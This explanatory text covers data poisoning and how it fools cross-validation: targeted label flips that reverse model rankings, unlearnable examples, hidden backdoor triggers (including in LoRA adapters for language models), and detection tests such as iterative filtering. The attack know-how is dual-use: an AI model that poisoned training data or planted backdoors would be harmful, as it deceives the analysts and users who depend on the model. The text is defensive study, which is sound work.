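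However, the weights can differ, so some mistakes count less than others, and cross-validation can rank two imperfect models in the wrong order. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and an attacker relabels 30% of the spam as legitimate but leaves legitimate emails alone. Misclassifying a legitimate email then has a weight of 1, while missing a spam email has a weight of only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
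|---|---|---|
| Legitimate emails misclassified | 8% | 2% |
| Spam emails misclassified | 8% | 18% |
| Clean error | 8% | 10% |
| Expected score on altered labels | 20.6% | 19.6% |

Filter B gets the better score, although its clean error is higher and it lets through more than twice as much spam. The attacker didn't need to see the sample or know the candidates, because relabelling spam improves the score of any filter that tends to let spam through. A perfect filter would score 15% and beat both, as the theorem guarantees, but the candidates rarely include one.

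Chen and colleagues also show that a model's clean error is at most its shortfall divided by the smallest weight. Filter B's shortfall is 4.6 points, so its clean error is at most 11.5%, and filter A's is at most 14%. Dividing by the largest weight instead gives the minimum clean error, which is 4.6% for B and 5.6% for A. The two ranges overlap from 5.6% to 11.5%, so an analyst who knew the exact flip rates still couldn't tell from the scores which filter was better.

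The assumption that a perfect model exists also matters. Suppose 60% of recipients would call a certain newsletter spam. The best answer is "spam", but after the attacker's relabelling only 42% of the copies carry that label, so a filter that answers "legitimate" gets a better score. Even the best possible model can therefore rank below a worse one. Chen and colleagues set aside problems like this one, where the input doesn't fully determine the label.

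### Eleven chosen flips

An attacker who knows the candidate models can reverse their order with far fewer flips. Suppose model A misclassifies 100 of 1,000 records and model B misclassifies 120. The attacker flips the labels of 11 records that A classifies correctly and B misclassifies. A now has 111 mistakes and B has 109, so the analyst chooses B, even though only 1.1% of the labels were changed. Flipping 1.1% of the labels at random would have shrunk A's expected lead from 20 mistakes to about 19.6.

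Flipping the label of a record that only B gets wrong changes the difference by two mistakes, so the attacker needs just over half as many flips as the size of A's lead. There are always enough such records, because if B makes 20 more mistakes than A, at least 20 records are ones that only B gets wrong. With more than two classes, the attacker changes each label to B's answer. Leading candidates are often separated by far fewer than 20 mistakes, and if the gap is only two, two flips put B ahead.

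The example holds the models fixed, but in a real cross-validation the flipped labels may also change the fold models. The false labels match B's mistakes, so training on them might teach A to make the same mistakes. A's score would then partly recover while its clean error got worse. An attacker who has the dataset and both training algorithms can run the cross-validation and adjust the flips until B wins. An attacker who hasn't seen the dataset but knows that B tends to misclassify short emails could flip labels on short emails and hope for a similar result.

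Altered held-out records can move each model's score by at most ε, so they cannot account for a lead of more than 2ε. With ε = 5%, that means a lead of more than 10 points, which is rare among serious candidates.

If only labels are in doubt, the analyst can save work by asking someone reliable to check only the labels on which the models disagree. In a two-class problem, a false label affects both models' scores equally when they give the same answer. In the example, the models disagree on between 20 and 220 of the 1,000 records, depending on how many mistakes A and B share. Correcting those labels restores the order of the existing fold models, but it doesn't undo the effect of training them on false labels.

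### Experiments with noisy validation sets

Most of the experimental evidence comes from research on label noise, meaning labels that are wrong by accident. Researchers in this field usually choose between models with a single held-out validation set instead of k folds, and they ask whether a set with wrong labels is good enough for this. The label errors in these experiments were not chosen to favour a particular model, so the results are more relevant to an oblivious attacker than to one who has seen the sample.

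Chen and colleagues argue that a noisy validation set is reliable. They also bound the sampling error: with 1,000 validation records, there is a 99% chance that a model's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy on noisy data by no more than 4.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a very bad model, but not to tell two good ones apart. The bound applies to one model fixed in advance. For the best of 100 candidates, the same reasoning gives 6.8 points.

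Chen and colleagues mostly tested choices between models that differ widely in accuracy. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the data, called epochs, and in later epochs it tends to memorise wrong labels, so the analyst has to decide which epoch's model to keep. They altered the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, wrong labels included, for validation. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the model from the last epoch had a test accuracy of 74.2%, while the model with the best accuracy on the noisy validation set reached 90.1%. When they flipped labels only between similar classes, such as deer to horse, the figures were 79.5% and 89.1%.

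They also used Clothing1M, a collection of a million images whose labels contain real errors. It comes with 14,000 validation images that have clean labels. Choosing the epoch on these instead of on 14,000 images with noisy labels made almost no difference. Ordinary training reached 68.99% with the clean validation set and 69.12% with the noisy one. For DivideMix, a more elaborate method designed for noisy labels, the best results were 74.65% with the clean set and 74.18% with the noisy one.

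Results on medical images are more mixed. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ordinary training and ten methods designed for noisy labels on seven datasets, running each experiment three times. They reported test accuracy at the best epoch, at the epoch with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation set, and averaged over the last few epochs. The first measure is optimistic because finding the best epoch requires the test set. Some of their results are below. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects for the other the records that look most likely to have true labels.

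| Dataset and source of wrong labels | Method | Best epoch | Chosen on noisy validation | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, 50% random flips | Ordinary | 93.82% | 92.99% | 52.25% |
| Tissue samples, 50% flips that depend on the image | Ordinary | 76.63% | 76.34% | 56.54% |
| Retinal photographs, labels from community health workers | Ordinary | 61.46% | 59.36% | 46.36% |
| Retinal photographs, labels from community health workers | Co-teaching | 48.18% | 36.86% | 38.25% |
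| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from reports by software | Ordinary | 43.07% | 34.31% | 37.08% |

With ordinary training on the tissue samples, using the noisy validation set to choose an epoch gave a model almost as good as the best one, even when the label flips depended on the image. On the chest X-rays, it gave a model nearly 9 points below the best and worse than the one at the end of training. On both the X-rays and this set of retinal photographs, four of the eleven methods did worse at the chosen epoch than at the end of training.

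Ma and colleagues also flipped 90% of the tissue labels at random. With nine classes, their formula keeps the true label 10% of the time and assigns each of the eight wrong labels 11.25% of the time. This violates the assumption in Chen and colleagues' theorem that the true label is the most common. For nine of the eleven methods, the model chosen on noisy validation data did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 11% of the time. One of these models was right on only 2.26% of test images, although the same method's best epoch reached 24.53%.

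All these results concern epochs of a single training run. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) give a clear case of reversal between two competing methods in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. They used CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 photographs with about 51 human annotations each, and made 40% of the training and validation labels wrong in a way that depended on the image. One model had first learned from the images without labels (self-supervised pretraining), and the other used Co-teaching.

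| | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

An analyst with only the noisy labels would have chosen the self-supervised model, which was 4.1 points worse. Its 0.6-point lead on those labels could easily be chance, but if the 40% of labels that were wrong had been flipped at random, the formula for ten classes predicts that Co-teaching would have led by about 2.3 points, with noisy accuracy of about 43% against 41%. Both models exceeded these predictions, the self-supervised one by about twice as much. It may have learned more of the pattern in the wrong labels, or more of the wrong labels may have fallen on images that it would have misclassified anyway. Either would break the assumption that the wrong labels depend only on the true class.

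This comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of noise, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence on a related choice. The survey includes a benchmark of methods that give each training record a trust score, remove the least trusted records and train on the rest. The analyst has to decide what share to remove, and the benchmark covered every multiple of 10% from 0 to 90%. It used 19 text and tabular datasets, with labels from automatic rules that were wrong for 3% to 50% of records, and involved training about 3 million models.

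When George and colleagues used a clean validation set to choose what share of records to remove, along with the other settings, filtering usually improved the final model. With a noisy validation set, filtering was no better than using all the data. In most of those cases, the settings chosen on the noisy set removed nothing, even where removing some records would have been better. Their explanation is that the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so a model that has learned the errors is not penalised for them. The automatic rules tend to fail on particular kinds of record, which makes their errors learnable in a way that random flips are not.

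George and colleagues tuned for low log loss, which may have contributed to the result. Log loss penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded label, and even random flips can reverse an order based on it. Suppose one model always gives the true label a probability of 90% and another always gives it 99%. On clean labels the more confident model has the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.11. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, the more confident model's loss rises to 0.47, while the other's rises only to 0.33. Both models have a clean error of zero, so the formula for random flips gives both an error rate of 10%. An analyst who suspects false labels has good reason to compare classifiers by their error rate, even after training them with log loss.

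George and colleagues leave data poisoning out of their study, but an attacker could produce the same kind of learnable errors on purpose, for instance by relabelling all spam from one sender. Overall, the evidence suggests that noisy labels can be good enough for choices with large differences between the options, such as when to stop training. The analyst can't count on this when the choice is close or the false labels follow a pattern.

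### Choosing settings

Analysts also use cross-validation to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the training algorithm doesn't learn by itself. When data may have been tampered with, one of the most important hyperparameters is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights in the model. Strong regularisation makes a model less sensitive to any small group of training records, including an attacker's, but too much prevents the model from learning real patterns.

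When labels are flipped at random, cross-validation can choose this setting's value reasonably well, because the value with the lowest clean error still has the lowest expected score. This changes if the altered records share a pattern.

Suppose 10% of the records are altered. A weakly regularised model learns their pattern and has an error of 10% on altered records and 12% on honest ones. A strongly regularised model ignores the pattern, so it has an error of 90% on altered records but only 6% on honest ones. The cross-validation scores are

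- weak: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 10% = 11.8%
- strong: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 90% = 14.4%

Cross-validation selects the weak setting, which has twice the error of the strong setting on clean data. At the same error rates, it would select the strong setting only if fewer than about 7% of the records were altered. A validation set of unaltered records would favour the strong setting however many of the other records were altered.

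In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) object to cross-validation because it draws its training and validation records from the same dataset, so both would contain the attacker's records in every split. They instead choose the strength of regularisation using a small trusted sample that the attacker cannot alter.

To test this, they simulated an attacker who knows everything about the training data, the model and the trusted sample. The attacker replaces up to 1,750 of 5,000 training records (35%) with copies of training records, flips the copies' labels, and then adjusts their inputs step by step to do as much damage as possible. Meanwhile, the defender adjusts the regularisation to keep the error on the trusted sample low. The three tasks were telling handwritten zeros from eights, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from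 frogs. The trusted sample had 500 records for the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues find that the test error of logistic regression without regularisation rises steeply as the attacker replaces more records. Fixing a very strong penalty in advance limits the rise, but the model then does worse when there is no attack, especially on aeroplanes and frogs. When the defender chooses the penalty strength using the trusted sample, the error rises only moderately under attack, and without an attack it is about as low as for the unregularised model. The chosen strength increases with the share of altered records and then levels off, so regularisation can compensate for the attack only up to a point.

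They also used five-fold cross-validation to choose a strength, and the model with this setting did badly under attack. But they ran the cross-validation on the clean dataset and kept the result fixed while the attacker altered the training data. The experiment therefore shows the danger of keeping a setting that suited clean data. It doesn't measure which setting cross-validation would have chosen on the tampered data. The case against cross-validating on tampered data rests on reasoning like that in the example above.

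A synthetic example in the same paper shows why the best regularisation strength depends on the attack. With 16 honest records in each class, a single well-placed false record substantially shifts the boundary between the classes in an unregularised logistic regression, but hardly moves it when regularisation is strong. The strength that works best on trusted data is highest when the false record is placed where it could do the most harm.

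These findings extend those of a workshop paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), which covered only logistic regression and one form of regularisation. In all three of its tasks, the chosen regularisation strength also increased with the share of altered records. The 2023 paper adds a second form of regularisation, which gave similar results, and small neural networks, for which choosing the right strength mattered even more. In its experiments, a larger trusted sample was not always better, partly because the simulated attacker could use it too.

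According to both papers, earlier research underestimated how well regularised models resist poisoning because it kept the regularisation fixed as the attack grew. This criticism is fair when the analyst has trusted records. An analyst who has only the tampered dataset cannot count on the same protection, because the attacker's records also influence the choice of regularisation setting.

George and colleagues later questioned whether tuning is the best use of trusted records. They found that filtering suspicious records helped only with a clean validation set, but they consider it wasteful to use clean records just to choose settings. They suggest also training on them, with a method that treats trusted and untrusted records differently. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised methods could use the trusted sample in other ways. They aimed to show that it can reduce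 the damage even if the analyst uses it only to tune an ordinary training algorithm.

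## When every record has been altered

The bound for a small tampered share is no help when an attacker alters every record. Such datasets exist, and researchers call their records unlearnable examples. Each training input contains a faint change that predicts its label, so a model learns the changes instead of the content. The labels stay correct, which makes this a clean-label attack.

The inventors of unlearnable examples wanted to protect personal data. People who post photographs online can't easily stop a company from collecting them to train a model, but they can first alter the photographs in ways human viewers don't notice, so that a model trained on them fails. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to error-minimising noise, which Huang and colleagues published in 2021, and warn that people could also use it maliciously or to hurt competitors.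 For example, someone could publish an altered dataset where dataset search engines will find it, a risk that Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) raise in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*. An analyst who downloads such a dataset has the same problem whatever the publisher's motive.

### A mark in every email

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 emails, half of them spam, and a filter trained on their content would classify 90% of new emails correctly. An attacker adds an invisible character to every email, one character for spam and a different one for legitimate mail. The analyst then trains a decision tree, which splits the emails by one feature at a time and stops splitting a group when all its emails have the same label. Splitting on the invisible character separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly, so the tree stops there and never uses the content.

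In five-fold cross-validation, each fold model learns this rule from 800 emails. The 200 held-out emails contain the same characters, so the cross-validation error is 0%. New emails contain neither character, so the tree gives them all the same label, which is wrong for half of them. The clean error is 50%, compared with an untampered baseline of 10%.

A perfect score might make the analyst suspicious, so the attacker can give 5% of the emails in each class the other class's character. When character and content disagree, the character is still right about twice as often as the content, so following it remains the best rule for this dataset. The cross-validation error is then a believable 5%, while the clean error is still 50%.

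### Results on photographs

Zhu and colleagues measured the same effect on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so guessing gets 10% right. Most of the methods they studied change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on the altered images and tested it on altered and clean versions of images outside the training set.

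| How the images change | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One random pattern per class | 100% | 10.46% |
| One pattern of 16 plain blocks per class | 100% | 15.27% |
| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 99.99% | 10.02% |
| NTGA, noise computed from a theory of very wide networks | 99.98% | 10.10% |
| Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's change depends on its neighbours' | 99.98% | 13.63% |

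These figures come from a single held-out set, but cross-validation would give much the same result. Even a small set of clean images would expose the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested what the network had learned by adding the noise made for one image to an image from a different class. The network predicted the class of the image the noise was made for at least 99.5% of the time, and the class of the image it was added to at most 0.2% of the time.

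The damage depends on the network. DenseNet-121, another standard design, reached about 81% clean accuracy after training on the random patterns and 83% after training on the autoregressive noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images. Its clean accuracy ranged from 31% to 77% across eight kinds of noise. It probably kept some useful features from pretraining. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also treats such pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples.

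Clean accuracy can also be higher partway through training than at the end. At the best learning rate and epoch, ResNet-18 reached 79% on clean images when trained on images with the random patterns, and 41% when trained on images with error-minimising noise. An analyst can't find that epoch using altered validation images, because accuracy on those keeps rising to nearly 100% as the network comes to rely on the noise.

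The method also works on tables of numbers and categories, where cross-validation is especially common. In *UTOPIA*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of strongly correlated columns. In each pair, they alter the column with more influence on the model to mislead the model, and plant a signal for the label in the other column. On KC1, a dataset with two classes, a small neural network's accuracy on clean records fell from 85% to 42%, worse than a coin toss. Alterations designed against one model also harmed ten others, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. He, Luo and colleagues report accuracy only on clean records, but a planted signal should raise the cross-validation score on a table just as it does on photographs.

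### Two tests that need no clean data

Zhu and colleagues propose two tests that an analyst can run on the suspect dataset alone. Both assess the dataset as a whole and don't identify individual altered records.

In the simple-model test, the analyst trains a very simple model on the whole dataset and measures its accuracy on the same data. A linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, classifies photographs poorly, reaching about 47% on clean CIFAR-10, 32% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 49% on TinyImageNet. Planted patterns are often much easier for it to learn, so the test flags the dataset as altered if accuracy exceeds 70%. The analyst can also use a two-layer neural network, which reaches 57% on clean CIFAR-10. A three-layer network fits clean data too well for the test to distinguish it from altered data.

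Zhu and colleagues prove that one random pattern per class makes a dataset perfectly separable by a linear model if the images are large enough. For N images in C classes, with d colour values per image and changes of size a on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of this is at least

1 − NC × (2e^(−da²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000, C = 10, d = 3,072 and a = 8/255, the expression is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With this many images, a guarantee would require about 250,000 colour values per image, or roughly 290 by 290 pixels. In practice, far smaller images are enough. A linear model built directly from the patterns correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images.

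The brightness-shift test uses a full-sized network:

1. Split the dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Make every training image much darker or much brighter, by subtracting or adding half of the full colour range.
3. Train the network on the shifted images and test it on the validation images at their normal brightness.
4. Flag the dataset if accuracy is above 70%.

The shift is about 16 times as large as the biggest planted change. On clean CIFAR-10, it disrupts the real content so much that ResNet-18's accuracy falls from about 92% to between 42% and 49%, but most planted patterns survive it.

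Some results for CIFAR-10 are below. Contrastive poisoning is noise designed to disrupt models that learn from unlabelled images. CUDA applies a different filter to each class of images, and its changes can be larger than 8.

| Dataset | Linear model | Two-layer network | Darker training images | Brighter training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100% |
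| Autoregressive noise | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| CUDA | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |

Zhu and colleagues write that the two-layer network and the darkening shift each detect every kind of alteration, but their results contain an exception to each claim. The two-layer network misses contrastive poisoning, and darkening and brightening both miss CUDA. Of the 30 altered datasets, the linear model missed six, the two-layer network one, darkening one and brightening two. Using both the two-layer network and darkening would have caught all 30.

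None of the tests flagged a clean dataset, but there were only three clean datasets, and all three are hard for simple models. On easier problems, the 70% threshold would flag clean data. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, logistic regression, a linear model, classified about 90% of clean MNIST digits correctly, so the simple-model test would almost certainly flag a clean copy of MNIST. The same is true of many tables. On the eight clean datasets that He and colleagues used, a small neural network was right on 80% to 97% of test records. To set a sensible threshold, the analyst needs to know roughly how well a simple model should do on clean data of the same kind.

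Data augmentation, which randomly changes the images during training to give the network more variety, can also defeat the simple-model test. Ordinary cropping and flipping can stop a linear model from reading the planted pattern, but a two-layer network can usually still read it. Stronger augmentation, which also resizes images, changes their colours and turns some of them grey, defeats the two-layer network too. With this augmentation, the two-layer network fitted 27.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 27.3% of images with error-minimising noise and 35.2% of those with block patterns. An analyst should therefore switch off strong augmentation for this test.

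However, strong augmentation is useful when training the final model, because it makes the planted pattern harder for that model to learn too. On data altered with error-minimising noise, it raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 10% to 76%. When Zhu and colleagues also added noise designed to confuse a two-layer network, clean accuracy reached 88%.

### Patterns that simple models cannot read

Hapuarachchi and Xiong repeated the linear test with logistic regression on eight altered versions of CIFAR-10. It fitted 48.04% of the clean images and between 76% and 100% of the images in seven of the altered versions. On the eighth, which used autoregressive noise, it fitted 48.75%, about the same as on clean images. They conclude that users cannot detect autoregressive noise through linear separability. This is true of linear models, but Zhu and colleagues detected the noise with both the two-layer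 network and the brightness shift.

Some newer methods are probably easier to detect. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, design their noise using only a linear classifier. Computing the noise for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, compared with more than 15 hours for one earlier method. The noise cuts ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 13%. They argue that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. Because their noise is designed to be learnable by a linear classifier, the linear test should detect it easily.

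An attacker can evade a simple-model test without giving up the attack only if effective noise doesn't have to be simple. The evidence is against a strict requirement, since autoregressive noise works on some networks even though a linear model can't learn it. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) instead explains effective noise by a drop in mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information falls along with accuracy in all the effective methods the paper examines. This explanation doesn't require the planted pattern to be simple, so it allows for effective noise that a two-layer network couldn't learn either.

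### When some records stay clean

Suppose the attacker in the email example marks only 800 of the 1,000 emails. Splitting on the invisible character now leaves a group of 200 unmarked emails, half of them spam, so the tree then splits this group by content. If 200 emails are enough to learn the content rule, the clean error returns to 10%. The cross-validation error is only 2%, because the fold models make no mistakes on the marked emails and misclassify 10% of the rest.

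Mixed sets of photographs behave similarly. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of CIFAR-10 in which five methods had altered part of the images. The table gives the average clean accuracy with 60% and 80% of the images altered, and Zhu and colleagues' results for 100%. The last column is an estimate that assumes the fold models classify every altered image correctly.

| Share of images altered | Clean accuracy | Estimated cross-validation accuracy |
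|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 100% | 10–15% | about 100% |

As the attacker alters more images, the cross-validation score improves while the model gets worse. Most of the damage comes from altering the last fifth of the images. With 80% of the images altered, the error in use would be five times the cross-validation error, but the model would still be good enough that its users might not notice anything wrong.

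When a training set mixes clean and altered images, nearly all of the model's accuracy comes from the clean ones. According to *When Priors Backfire*, adding altured images to a clean subset improves accuracy only slightly over training on the clean subset alone. Liu and colleagues go further and say that unlearnable examples have a fundamental limit, which is that they cannot greatly reduce accuracy when part of the dataset is clean. On this view, the harm is mostly that the altered images are wasted as training data.

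There is some evidence against such a general rule. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a noticeable drop in accuracy at every tested mixture of clean and altered images. When every image is altered, its method does less damage than most, lowering clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 28%.

The result also depends on which records stay clean. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) altered only some classes of CIFAR-10, in one case only the birds. The trained model mistook clean images from the altered classes for other classes, but rarely mistook images from other classes for the altered ones. This would be expected if the model had learned to recognise birds by the planted pattern, because it would then assign birds without the pattern to other classes. Clean pictures of frogs and ships do not correct this. If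 the model missed every clean bird, its clean error would be about 10 percentage points higher than the cross-validation estimate, which is the most that the bound allows when 10% of records are altered.

### Screening a mixed dataset

The brightness-shift test becomes less reliable as the share of altered images falls. Zhu and colleagues tried the darkening version on five kinds of noise. With 60% or more of the images altered, accuracy was above the 70% threshold for all five kinds. It was above the threshold for two kinds with 40% altered, and for only one with 20% altered.

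To find the altered images themselves, Yu and colleagues make use of the fact that networks learn planted patterns faster than real content. In a dataset that was half altered, accuracy on held-out altered images approached 100% within a few epochs for two common kinds of noise, while accuracy on clean images rose slowly. Their method, called iterative filtering, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, train a classifier briefly on one half and test it on the other.
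2. Treat the held-out images that it misclassifies as probably clean, and give them a new label, for example "clean frog" instead of "frog".
3. Repeat with new random halves until a round relabels fewer than 2% of the images.

The new labels teach the classifier to call clean frogs "clean frog", so it correctly guesses "frog" by luck less often, and the method mistakes fewer clean images for altered ones. After some rounds, the method also trains a classifier on the images still suspected of tampering and uses it to recover altered images that earlier rounds relabelled by mistake. The procedure resembles cross-validation, except that a correct prediction on a held-out image counts as evidence of tampering.

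Yu and colleagues measure the average of two error rates, the share of clean images that the method flags and the share of altered images that it misses. Guessing would give 50%. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Kind of noise | 20% altered | 40% altered | 60% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 11.4% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| One changed pixel per image | 7.1% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
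| Synthetic patterns that a linear model can read | 40.0% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Error-minimising, strengthened against defences | 46.2% | 13.3% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Autoregressive | 49.0% | 41.5% | 36.9% | 21.7% |

Iterative filtering did well on most kinds of noise when at least 40% of the images were altered. It did poorly on autoregressive noise throughout, and was little better than guessing on three of the five kinds when only 20% of the images were altered. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, it did better with 20% altered, with average errors of 13% to 16% on the three kinds of noise tested. Two backdoor detectors did worse overall, and one of them, TeCo, was no better than guessing.

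Finding the altered images brought only a modest gain in accuracy. With 80% of CIFAR-10 altered, Yu and colleagues used an image-generating model to clean the images their method had flagged, and average clean accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.6%. With 60% altered, it rose by less than half a point. They consider the weak detection at 20% less important because so small a share of altered images hardly affects accuracy. That is reasonable if the altered images are spread evenly over the classes, but detection would matter a great deal if they made up two entire classes out of ten, because the model might then fail on both.

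## Targeted attacks and backdoors that leave average accuracy unchanged

An attacker who alters every record can ruin a model's accuracy on clean data, so even a small clean sample would expose the attack. An attack that aims for only one particular error is much harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster plans to send a certain email next month and alters some of the training data so that the spam filter will let it through. If the attack works, this error raises the filter's error rate on clean data by the probability that a new email is that exact one, which is practically zero. The email isn't in the dataset, so cross-validation never tests a model on it. The score can change only if the alterations also make the filter misclassify other emails.

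A backdoor affects more inputs, but only those that contain the trigger. If a share t of incoming emails contain it,

error in use = (1 − t) × error on ordinary emails + t × error on emails with the trigger.

Before the attacker starts using the backdoor, t is close to zero. After that, the attacker chooses its value, much as the intruder in Cárdenas and Baras's example chose how often to intrude, so no one can predict t from data collected earlier.

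### Ten records with a trigger

Take a dataset of 1,000 emails in which ten are spam messages that contain an odd phrase and carry the label "legitimate". In ten-fold cross-validation, each fold model trains on about nine of the ten. Suppose nine are enough for it to learn that the phrase means "legitimate", and that the fold models classify 92% of the other 990 emails correctly. The number of correct answers is then

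0.92 × 990 + 10 = 920.8,

which gives an accuracy of 92.1%. Without the attack it would have been 92.0%. The standard 95% margin for a score from 1,000 records is about 1.7 points, some twenty times the difference. The altered emails even raise the score slightly, because a fold model that has learned the backdoor agrees with the attacker's labels on all ten.

A filter that ignored the phrase would score lower. It would recognise about 92% of the ten messages as spam, and cross-validation would count each of those answers as a mistake. With the same accuracy on the other emails, it would have about 911.6 answers counted as correct, a score of 91.2%. An analyst choosing between the two filters by score would pick the one with the backdoor. On untampered emails, none of which contain the phrase, both filters would score 92%. On new spam containing the phrase, the filter with the backdoor would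 be wrong every time, and the other would be wrong about 8% of the time.

This example satisfies the bound for a small tampered share. With ε = 1%, the bound allows the score to differ from the clean accuracy by at most one point, apart from sampling error, and the actual difference is at most a tenth of a point. The bound applies only to average accuracy, so it doesn't limit errors that the average doesn't include.

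The arithmetic changes a little if the fold models see too few altered examples to learn the backdoor reliably. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines this for small add-ons that adapt a language model to a task, using a training set of roughly 550 examples. The backdoor worked about half the time with 19 altered examples and more than 90% of the time with 23, while clean accuracy stayed essentially constant. With 24 altered examples, five-fold cross-validation would train each fold model on about 19, so the backdoor would be unreliable in the fold models but reliable in the final model. The altered examples would still add only about 12 mistakes, changing the score by about 2 percentage points.

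### Label flips and backdoors compared

The table compares random label flips with a backdoor, using Khan and Abusaqer's experiments on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the training images altered. It gives the accuracy of the trained models on clean images, along with an estimate of the accuracy that cross-validation would have produced. The estimate weights accuracy on unaltered and altered images by their shares of the dataset.

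| | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no tampering | 82.95% | 76.65% | 84.55% |
| Clean accuracy, label flips | 79.75% | 70.05% | 83.95% |
| Estimated cross-validation accuracy, label flips | 72% | 63% | 76% |
| Clean accuracy, backdoor | 82.50% | 76.40% | 83.85% |
| Estimated cross-validation accuracy, backdoor | 84% | 79% | 85% |
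| Images with the trigger given the attacker's label | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

The flips would lower the score by 9 to 13 points. The backdoor would raise it by 1 to 2 points, although it gives the attacker almost complete control over the model's predictions on images with the trigger.

The largest loss of clean accuracy that Khan and Abusaqer measured for a backdoor was 3.3 points, for the linear support vector machine with 20% of the images altered. The same estimate puts that model's cross-validation accuracy at about 79%, 2 points above its accuracy without tampering. A backdoor can therefore also lower accuracy on clean data, and the altered records in the held-out folds can hide that loss too.

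### One bird among thousands of photographs

An attacker can cause an error on a single input without any trigger. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration on neural networks trained from scratch. They faintly altered some of the training photographs in CIFAR-10, left every label correct, and aimed to make the network classify one chosen, unaltered photograph of a bird as a dog.

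To see whether the attack was visible during training, Huang and colleagues altered 0%, 0.5% or 5% of the images and trained 72 networks on each version, with different random seeds. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three groups, and they could not tell the groups apart by their training or validation curves.

The results for the chosen bird were very different. Huang and colleagues used a loss that is positive when the network doesn't classify the bird as a dog and negative when it does. The loss settled around 12 without tampering, near zero with 0.5% of the images altered, and around −6 with 5% altered. At 5%, almost all the networks classified the bird as a dog. The victim would not normally see this measurement, because only the attacker knows which photograph to check.

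This comparison covers one bird, and Huang and colleagues judged the curves by eye, so it could have missed a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. In their other experiments, which used more targets, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time with 1% of the images altered, depending on the network design and the classes involved. Overall accuracy dropped noticeably only when they altered 10%. They also attacked a commercial Google service without knowing its training method. Altering 0.5% of the images caused the intended error more than 15% of the time and had little effect on validation accuracy.

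They also used the technique to try to raise the error on all images, but the error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that the alterations are more constrained when they must affect many images at once. At least for this technique, lowering average accuracy was harder than causing targeted errors.

Cross-validation on the altered dataset would not have revealed the attack. An altered photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog", so a network that classifies it as a dog is counted as correct.

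### Two changed labels

An attacker who can change only training labels may need to change very few. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with labels so that the resulting model approves the loan. They ask how many labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives a particular input the answer the attacker wants.

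In a set of 1,404 handwritten zeros and fours, changing two labels was enough to make a classifier read one particular 0 as a 4. A linear classifier can therefore misread this 0 while disagreeing with the original labels on only two records, or 0.14% of the data. That difference is much smaller than cross-validation can reliably measure.

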